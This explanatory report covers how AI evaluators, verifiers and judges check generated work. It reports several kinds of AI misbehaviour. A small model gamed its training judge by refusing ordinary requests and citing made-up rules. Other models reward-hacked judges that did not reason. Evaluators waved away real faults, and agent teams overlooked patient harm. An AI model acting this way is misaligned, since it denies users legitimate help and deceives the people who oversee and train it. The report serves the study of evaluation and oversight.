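Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and the evaluator passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts it accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 54/66, or about 82%, of the accepted answers are right. If it passes 70% of wrong answers, it accepts 28 of them, and the share falls to 54/82, or about 66%. That is little better than the 60% a user would get with no evaluator at all. In general, if the generator is right with probability p, and the evaluator passes right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then

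share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Now let the generator try again, independently, whenever the stricter evaluator rejects a draft:

| Attempt | Questions still open | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| 2 | 34 | 18.4 | 4.1 | 82% |
| 3 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 82% |

After three attempts, the loop has accepted about 79 right answers and 17 wrong ones. The user has many more right answers than a single draft would give, but also more wrong answers marked as passed. The share of accepted answers that are right stays at 82% because each new draft has the same odds as the first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) therefore treats this share, called the evaluator's precision, as the limit that accuracy approaches as the number of attempts grows.

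The share of accepted answers that are right can even fall with more retries when some questions are harder than others. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest, which still averages 60%. Again, 82% of the drafts accepted in the first round are right. But most rejected drafts are for hard questions, so most retries are too, and with unlimited attempts only 76% of accepted answers are right.

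Feedback can change these odds, which is the main reason for giving it. If it raises the generator's accuracy from 60% to 80% on the second attempt, 92% of the answers accepted in that round are right. If the generator instead learns only to make wrong answers look acceptable, b rises and the share of accepted answers that are right falls.

Evaluators' measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of evaluators used in training, reports a model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of maths problems and failed 16.2% of right ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time, 79% of the answers this evaluator accepts would be right. The same review describes a stricter evaluator, AceMath-7B-RM, that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With the same generator, about 98% of the answers it accepts would be right, but the generator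 would have to write an average of 2.7 drafts for each one accepted. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

### Proof checkers, tests and models as evaluators

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. This makes b in the formula effectively zero, so every accepted proof is valid however weak the generator is, and extra attempts can only help. When a proof fails, the checker also reports which step it could not accept, which gives the generator a specific error to fix. The checker cannot confirm that the formal statement means what the user intended, so someone has to check the translation into formal language separately.

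Most tasks have no such checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that for ordinary code and reasoning, developers have only imperfect evaluators, such as tests and model judges, which pass some wrong solutions.

The Reflexion experiments show how much the quality of the tests matters. GPT-4 started at about 80% on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and the loop raised accuracy to 91%. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell to 77%. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider rejecting a correct program less harmful than passing a wrong one, because the model may identify the test as faulty and keep its program, whereas a false pass ends the loop immediately.

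A model evaluator can comment on things no test covers, but it accepts faulty work more readily than a test does, especially its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models fail to correct errors in their own text that they do correct in someone else's. Across fourteen open models, the failure rate averages 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text cuts that rate by 89.3%, so the models can often find the error but need a prompt to do it.

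This is a reason to present the draft to the evaluator in a fresh call, as somebody else's work. That may not be enough if the same model handles both calls, because it can make the same mistake twice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that models gain little from checking their own solutions or those of closely related models, and attributes this to the checkers accepting wrong solutions.

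### Revising without outside feedback

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked whether models could correct their reasoning with nothing to go on but their own review. Earlier papers had reported gains, but some of them had used the known answers to decide when to stop. A loop run in that way never touches an answer that is already right, so it can only improve. When Huang and colleagues took the known answers away, the gains became losses:

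| | First answer | Two unaided rounds | Known answer decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Asking them to review their answers also seems to have hinted that something was wrong, most visibly on commonsense questions, where the wrong options are often plausible and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply.

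Newer models do better, though not everywhere. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang's accounting explains why a strong model has the most to lose. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

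change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH,

so revision helps only if A is below R / (R + H).

Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a reasoning model, so it writes out long working before it answers. When it revised its answers on GSM8K, it corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers and changed 31 of its 1,220 right answers to wrong ones. It was about ten times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it still ended with four fewer right answers. At those rates, revision would raise a model's score only if its first-answer accuracy were below about 91%, and this model's was 92.5%. A length limit cut short about half of its first attempts, so the rates might differ with a higher limit. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, started with a lower accuracy and gained 6.5 points.

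Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They chose tasks on which a second look seemed likely to help, and tested five models or model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini Pro. The largest gains came on logical formulas, where a model can check its answer by substituting the values back in. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%, a net gain that was not statistically significant. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, which leaves less for a second pass to fix.

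The unqualified 2023 claim that models can't correct their own reasoning no longer holds. But Stav and colleagues only compared a single call to a model with two or three calls, and did not test whether a vote among independent answers would have helped as much. Bertalanič and Fortuna's self-correction results have a similar gap. Accuracy tended to rise with each round in which models revised their answers alone, but every answer was chosen by a vote among ten copies. On GSM-Hard, each turn also had a tight length limit, so revising gave the model more space to work through the problem.

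### A loop that builds whole applications

Rajasekaran (2026) built a loop at Anthropic that works on a much larger scale, described in *Harness design for long-running application development*. A harness is the software that runs a model's loop, supplies its tools and manages what it reads. Rajasekaran's harness had three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.5.

The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It left out technical detail because an early mistake there would have spread to everything built on it. The generator then worked through the specification in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for a level editor listed 27 criteria. Such a contract defines what counts as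 finished, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess and the generator can't choose an easier target afterwards.

The evaluator graded the running program on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Its feedback was specific enough to act on. For example, the evaluator reported that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only at the two corners of the drag, and it identified the function that was failing to run.

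Rajasekaran's criteria for an earlier version, which designed web pages, were design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The first two counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two. Both agents read the criteria, and even the first drafts, written before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without them. Part of the benefit therefore came from telling the generator what was wanted, as in the sentence-writing task that Huang and colleagues retested. The criteria's wording also had side effects, as when the phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one particular look.

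Separating the two roles was not enough to produce a good evaluator. In early runs, Claude as evaluator would find a real fault, argue that it didn't matter, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appeared only in unusual cases. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disputed, and changed the instructions to correct them. This was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

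The main comparison used a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the player's input. The harness produced a richer program with playable games, although some bugs remained and one level had a wall that the player couldn't get past.

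The difference is striking, but it comes from one request, and the harness's designer judged the results. The harness's budget would also have covered about 22 single-agent attempts, and its planner had expanded the request to 16 features. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution.

A later run gives a better idea of what checking costs. With the newer Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator inspect only complete builds. The task was to build a music production program that runs in the browser. The run cost $124.70, including $10.39 for three inspections and $42.77 for the two rebuilds that followed the first two. In the first inspection, the evaluator found that users could not move audio clips along the timeline, and in the second, that the record button captured no sound. Both were central functions that the generator had displayed but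 not implemented. The evaluator was less useful for judging the quality of the music, because Claude can't hear.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to check proofs

Rajasekaran improved an evaluator by rewriting its instructions. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead trained an evaluator to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, because many have no final answer to compare, and faulty reasoning can still reach the right number. Models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. The team proceeded in four steps.

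**The verifier.** The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then predict its score. If the mathematicians gave a proof a score of s and the verifier predicted s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

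**The meta-verifier.** The verifier could still earn that reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than a new assessment by mathematicians would be.

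**The generator.** The team next trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. For output in the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (the meta-verifier's rating),

where s′ is now the score that the generator gives itself and s the verifier's score. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns nothing. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns up to 0.24, and a perfect proof correctly assessed earns up to 1. Before this training, a generator that had to write and assess a proof in one go tended to declare it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws.

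As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labeled examples. For each new proof, the team ran many independent criticisms and had the meta-verifier check each reported fault several times. The proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed criticisms supported, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no faults. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. It replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

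For the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, writing a criticism each time. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight criticisms, and wrote a revision for every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

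Mathematicians graded those contest proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier and are much better evidence than the team's one-attempt comparisons with other models, which the verifier graded. The scores also show that the verifier rarely rejects valid proofs. If it failed a valid proof even 1% of the time, independently on each check, the proof would pass all 64 checks only about half the time.

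Running 64 checks would almost certainly catch a flaw that each check misses 70% of the time, but a flaw that the model can't recognise would pass all of them, just as a vote can't remove an error that every copy shares. The search also took a lot of computation, with up to 512 revisions per round, so the contest results don't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of making so many attempts.

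### When another round is worth its cost

Rajasekaran found that the evaluator was worth its cost on work just beyond what the generator could do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 handled many parts of a build without the checking that Opus 4.5 had needed, so the evaluator became an unnecessary expense for those parts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the general point that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

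The feedback also has to contain information the generator can use. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with general ones, and 0 when rewriting without comments. The content of the comments mattered much less for speeding up programs, where the three scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

Most of the improvement tends to come early. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, the program-speed score, averaged over three models, rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 after the second and 28.8 after the third. The score on a task that required including many given words was still rising in the third round, from 46.7 to 49.7, probably because each round could add words missing from the previous draft.

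A loop can also run longer than necessary. In the worked example of Anthropic's 2024 recipe, the task is to write a small data structure with three fast operations, and the first draft does this. But the instructions allow the evaluator to pass a draft only if the evaluator has no further suggestions, so it sends the draft back for error handling, type hints and documentation. A model can almost always produce another suggestion, so a loop with this criterion may never finish.

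More rounds of revision can make good work worse. When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 reconsider its clues in the word game Codenames, it changed the clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version of a web page to the last one. Both cases are reasons to keep every draft and return the best one, if the evaluator can identify it.

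Another safeguard is to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. Zhang trained small classifiers to make this decision, using signals such as the model's confidence. On the yes-or-no reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the useful revisions and left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records aren't enough to confirm in every case that the test questions were separate from those used to tune the classifiers.

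## Where model evaluators go wrong

A model evaluator can be biased by things that don't make an answer right or wrong, such as the order in which it reads the answers, their length or which model wrote them. To measure such a bias, researchers change one of these features, keep everything else the same, and count how often the verdict changes. A bias pushes verdicts in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over many verdicts as random mistakes tend to.

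### Position and length

Position bias affects evaluators that compare two answers. Researchers test for it by showing the evaluator the same pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the evaluator picks the first answer both times, it has picked a different answer each time, so at least one of its verdicts is unsound.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers in March and April 2026. A judge with no position bias would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was 19 points away. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, so repeating a judgment doesn't expose the bias. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in several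 models, including GPT-5.4, so those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

The bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split in that test. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of machine-written summaries on which Haiku's choice depended on the order. It picked the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the one shown first in both orders for only one.

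Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the layout of the prompt also affects judges' choices. Their four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. When they had to name a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs. The summaries were about equally long and very similar in content, so the judges may have relied on position when they could find little difference in quality.

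The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This cancels the bias but discards information. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested older open models and found that 55.4% of pairs produced contradictory verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if verdicts were random.

Zarei and colleagues tried two further remedies while having the judges assess each quality of a summary separately. One let the judge answer "Equal", and the other had it write an analysis before choosing. The table gives the share of comparisons on which the verdict changed with the order, for prompts with the summaries first:

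| Judge | Neither remedy | "Equal" only | Analysis only | Both | Same winner in both orders, with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

Either remedy alone sometimes made the problem worse, but the two together always reduced it. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that with both remedies the judges called most pairs equal and seldom named a consistent winner. No people rated these summaries, so the experiment shows that the judges became more consistent but not whether they became more accurate.

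Evidence on whether evaluators favour longer text is mixed. In the same study, the longer of two summaries won 74% of the comparisons, though it was typically only about 14 words longer. Zarei and colleagues then put the summaries through a loop in which a program counted the words and sent back any draft that missed its target length. Once the lengths were nearly equal, the longer summary won 57% of the comparisons. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can hold more facts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they used a single set of judging instructions and warn against generalising from it.

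### Work by the same model or family

A judge from a strong model family may prefer that family's answers because they are better. To control for this, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. For instance, they checked whether a Yi model's answers got more support from a Yi judge than from judges of other families. Judges from all four families they tested favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler comparison, which ignored the quality of the answers, had put the preference at 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, but after the correction both were 7.6 points.

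Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They assigned about twice as high a probability to each token of that text as to each token of other text, and the preference shrank by 61% once the analysis accounted for this difference.

Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether programs met a rubric, a list of separate yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion was a software test with a known result, and the researchers counted how often the judge marked failed tests as passed. GPT-5 showed the strongest bias, making this mistake about 20 times as often with its own programs as with those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet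 4.5, and Qwen 3 235B showed no such preference.

A strong model's failures may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how difficult they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest. The models judged programs in separate calls from those that wrote them, so a fresh context does not prevent self-preference. On a different benchmark, for instruction following, judges showed less self-preference when they used rubrics than when they chose between two answers. A vote among five judges from different developers reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

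Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies overstated self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong will probably also struggle to judge answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer by chance. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose it. Llama 3.1 8B had favoured its own inferior answers to everyday requests 39.1% of the time, but subtracting the rate at which it favoured other models' inferior answers left only 6.8 percentage points. About half of the earlier findings they retested lost statistical significance. The retest mostly covered older models, so it doesn't settle the question for GPT-5.

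Reference answers have not removed self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own output with or without a reference. Judges can also still reach the wrong verdict when they have a reference. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models a question, the reference answer and a student's solution. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The leading judges scored 92% to 97% on maths but only 76% to 80% on a test of common sense.

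### Leniency towards plausible work

A lenient evaluator passes wrong work because it reads well or follows a sensible-looking method. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones, in every pairing of models. In 85% to 100% of the mistaken endorsements reviewed, the critic had accepted the generator's framing of the problem without checking it. One judge, gpt-oss, worked through the answer itself when it saw only one side, but tended to skip this step when it saw opening statements from both the generator and the critic.

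Laddha and colleagues found that trying to correct an evaluator by telling it to be strict can replace one error with another. When they told Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7%, apparently because it began to reject correct solutions. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%. Neither instruction had much effect on the best judges when they gave quick verdicts.

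Confident wording may encourage leniency, but the evidence is indirect. When Laddha and colleagues had groups of three judges discuss their verdicts, no group matched its best member working alone. They suggest that a confident wrong verdict can persuade a judge that was right to change its verdict, though they didn't vary the tone to test this.

An evaluator's confidence is also an uncertain guide to whether reasoning is flawed. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities that models assigned to their words to detect seriously flawed reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.80 for the agent that built an argument but only 0.63 for the agent that audited it.

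### Critics that invent flaws

The opposite error is to report a fault that isn't there. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. It caught many bugs but also made some up, and people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone.

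Newer models still invent flaws, and how often depends on the subject. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers scientific papers without planted errors. A panel rejected 67% of the mathematical errors that leading systems reported in machine-learning papers and 30% of those in astrophysics papers, but only 3% of their more general complaints. In *PatRe* (2026), models examining patent applications were both too harsh and too lenient in applying the rule about which kinds of invention qualify for a patent. Their fabrication rate was 72.8%, and they missed 48.8% of the real defects.

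Some of these counts may be too high, because researchers often compare criticisms with a list of known flaws that may be incomplete. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) re-examined 100 criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing on such a list. Its authors judged that 67 of these criticisms were not really mistaken: 40 were valid but more specific than the listed flaw, and 27 were plausible points that the list lacked. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by judges of factual answers and found that none was clearly a false alarm. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error.

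When real faults are rare, even an evaluator with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a serious fault and the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will raise about ten false alarms for every real fault it finds. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this as the main problem with the mature evaluators of an educational AI product. Software maintainers have faced the same problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project ended its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports confirmed as real bugs below 5%.

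### Why shared errors matter more than average accuracy

One evaluator can be more accurate than another and still accept more wrong answers. Suppose a generator gets 80 of 100 answers right. An evaluator built on the same model accepts all 80, but also accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes. An unrelated evaluator rejects 15 right answers and accepts only 5 wrong ones. The first evaluator is more accurate, with 85 correct verdicts against 80, but only 84% of the answers it accepts are right (80 of 95), compared with 93% for the unrelated evaluator (65 of 70). The unrelated evaluator's mistaken rejections mostly lead to extra attempts.

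Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can achieve. Laddha and colleagues give a formula for a panel of K judges, each wrong with probability e, where r is the correlation between their errors:

variance of the panel's error = (1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

The variance measures how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question. When it is high, the judges tend to be wrong together, so their majority is wrong too. With an error rate of e = 0.1, a single judge has a variance of 0.09. Three judges with independent errors lower it to 0.03, and their majority is wrong on only 2.8% of questions. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.8, the variance is about 0.08, barely lower than for one judge, and even an unlimited number of judges would only lower it to 0.072.

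In their own experiment, the best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. That is a difference of about 39 verdicts out of 64,824, too small to distinguish from chance.

Judges on other panels also show how often errors can overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families reduced the overlap but left much of it. The panel's 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still beat every individual judge.

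Unanimity is weak evidence when all the evaluators are models. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some explicitly instructed to find fault, all agreed that the OpenSSL software had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### When agents in a team check less

Adding agents can also reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All agents in a team used the same Claude model.

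In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Using a more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a team safer or less safe.

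The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice the harm, and to fix it once they noticed it. Coders tended to keep to their own part of the work. On the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker on the news task. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the agents' records. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but its errors could still affect this explanation.

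Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably help either. In the most dependable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder was responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but teams using Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short of a single agent on the news task.

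### Judges that reason, used in training

A judge that reasons before its verdict usually scores better on a fixed set of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a judge also provides better rewards for training. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges scored immediately and others reasoned first. They then trained other models to earn high scores from the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge assess the results.

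Training models against judges that didn't reason led to reward hacking. The models' scores from those judges rose nearly to the maximum, while their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving a smaller judge rubrics written by the gold-standard judge made the two agree more closely but did not prevent reward hacking.

With reasoning judges, scores from the gold-standard judge, which the researchers had chosen as their measure of success, kept rising during training. More reasoning helped, and the judges had to learn from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

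A Llama 3.1 8B model learned to deceive the judge used to train it. It refused ordinary requests, cited made-up rules to justify the refusal, and added an assessment praising its own response. Researchers read more than 100 of its outputs and found this pattern in all of them. The gold-standard judge had the same weakness, so its rising scores didn't reveal the problem. Rewriting that judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't help.

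The deception also worked outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the small model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this result doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would also have been deceived.

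## Two debaters before a judge: the rules and the original argument

A model can learn to deceive the judge that rewards it, as the small Llama model did. Judged debate adds a second model that earns its reward by exposing such tricks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the idea as a game:

1. Both debaters read a question.
2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
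3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner, for instance the one who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Both debaters are copies of one model, which learns by self-play, as AlphaZero learned chess and Go. As one copy gets better at arguing, the other faces a stronger opponent and has to improve too. After training, users can take the opening answer without running a debate. Human verdicts are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict them and letting it judge most of the debates.

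Debaters have opposed rewards, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies, even though rewarding a model for convincing people may sound like training it to deceive. If both were instead rewarded whenever both were honest, they could settle on a consistent set of lies, because the developer has no independent measure of honesty.

### How a dispute narrows to one point

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, and the debate has reduced a question about every destination in the world to one about how long a passport takes.

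The debate ends when one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. A judge who stopped the debate after the opening answers would have missed the passport problem, and one who stopped it after Alice's objection would have missed the faster service.

A full comparison would cover beaches, temperatures, prices and many other places, with replies to each point and replies to those replies. These arguments form a tree too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through it. Because strong debaters choose the points most likely to win, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game between two Go professionals can guess which is the better player without understanding the moves.

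This works only if debaters can't change paths. If Alice responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Alice loses, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question and judge.

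A game that Irving and colleagues played informally shows why an honest debater might have the advantage. Two players see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and one of them has to lie about whether it shows a cat or a dog. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and the honest player can settle a dispute about colour by revealing one true pixel.

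The honest player usually won. But OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter summary of the work, reports that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie. A fluent language model may be able to do this more easily than a person.

The claim also holds only if the debaters are roughly equal in skill, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same model on both sides largely solves this problem, although speaking first or last may still be an advantage.

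The judge has to be able to settle the final point. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice names one lemma as the first mistake. The debaters then narrow the dispute to a single inference. A judge who has never heard of a "free functor" may still see that the inference follows from three statements both sides accept. Because Alice said this lemma was the first mistake, she can't then move on to another. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that real people might miss a hidden flaw, or reject a sound argument because they already disbelieve its conclusion.

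Debaters must also be free to attack any step, and one proven flaw must be enough to win. Otherwise Bob could make a misleading point alongside an emotionally convincing one and keep the credit for the second after Alice refuted the first. This rule works poorly for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, because one piece can fail without changing the conclusion. Debaters might solve this by stating their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if that confidence was overstated.

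Finally, some questions are too hard to resolve within the length of a debate. The judge should then reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that admission against an opponent who claims to know. If judges accepted the admission too readily, debaters could plead ignorance about everything.

### What a limited judge can decide with help

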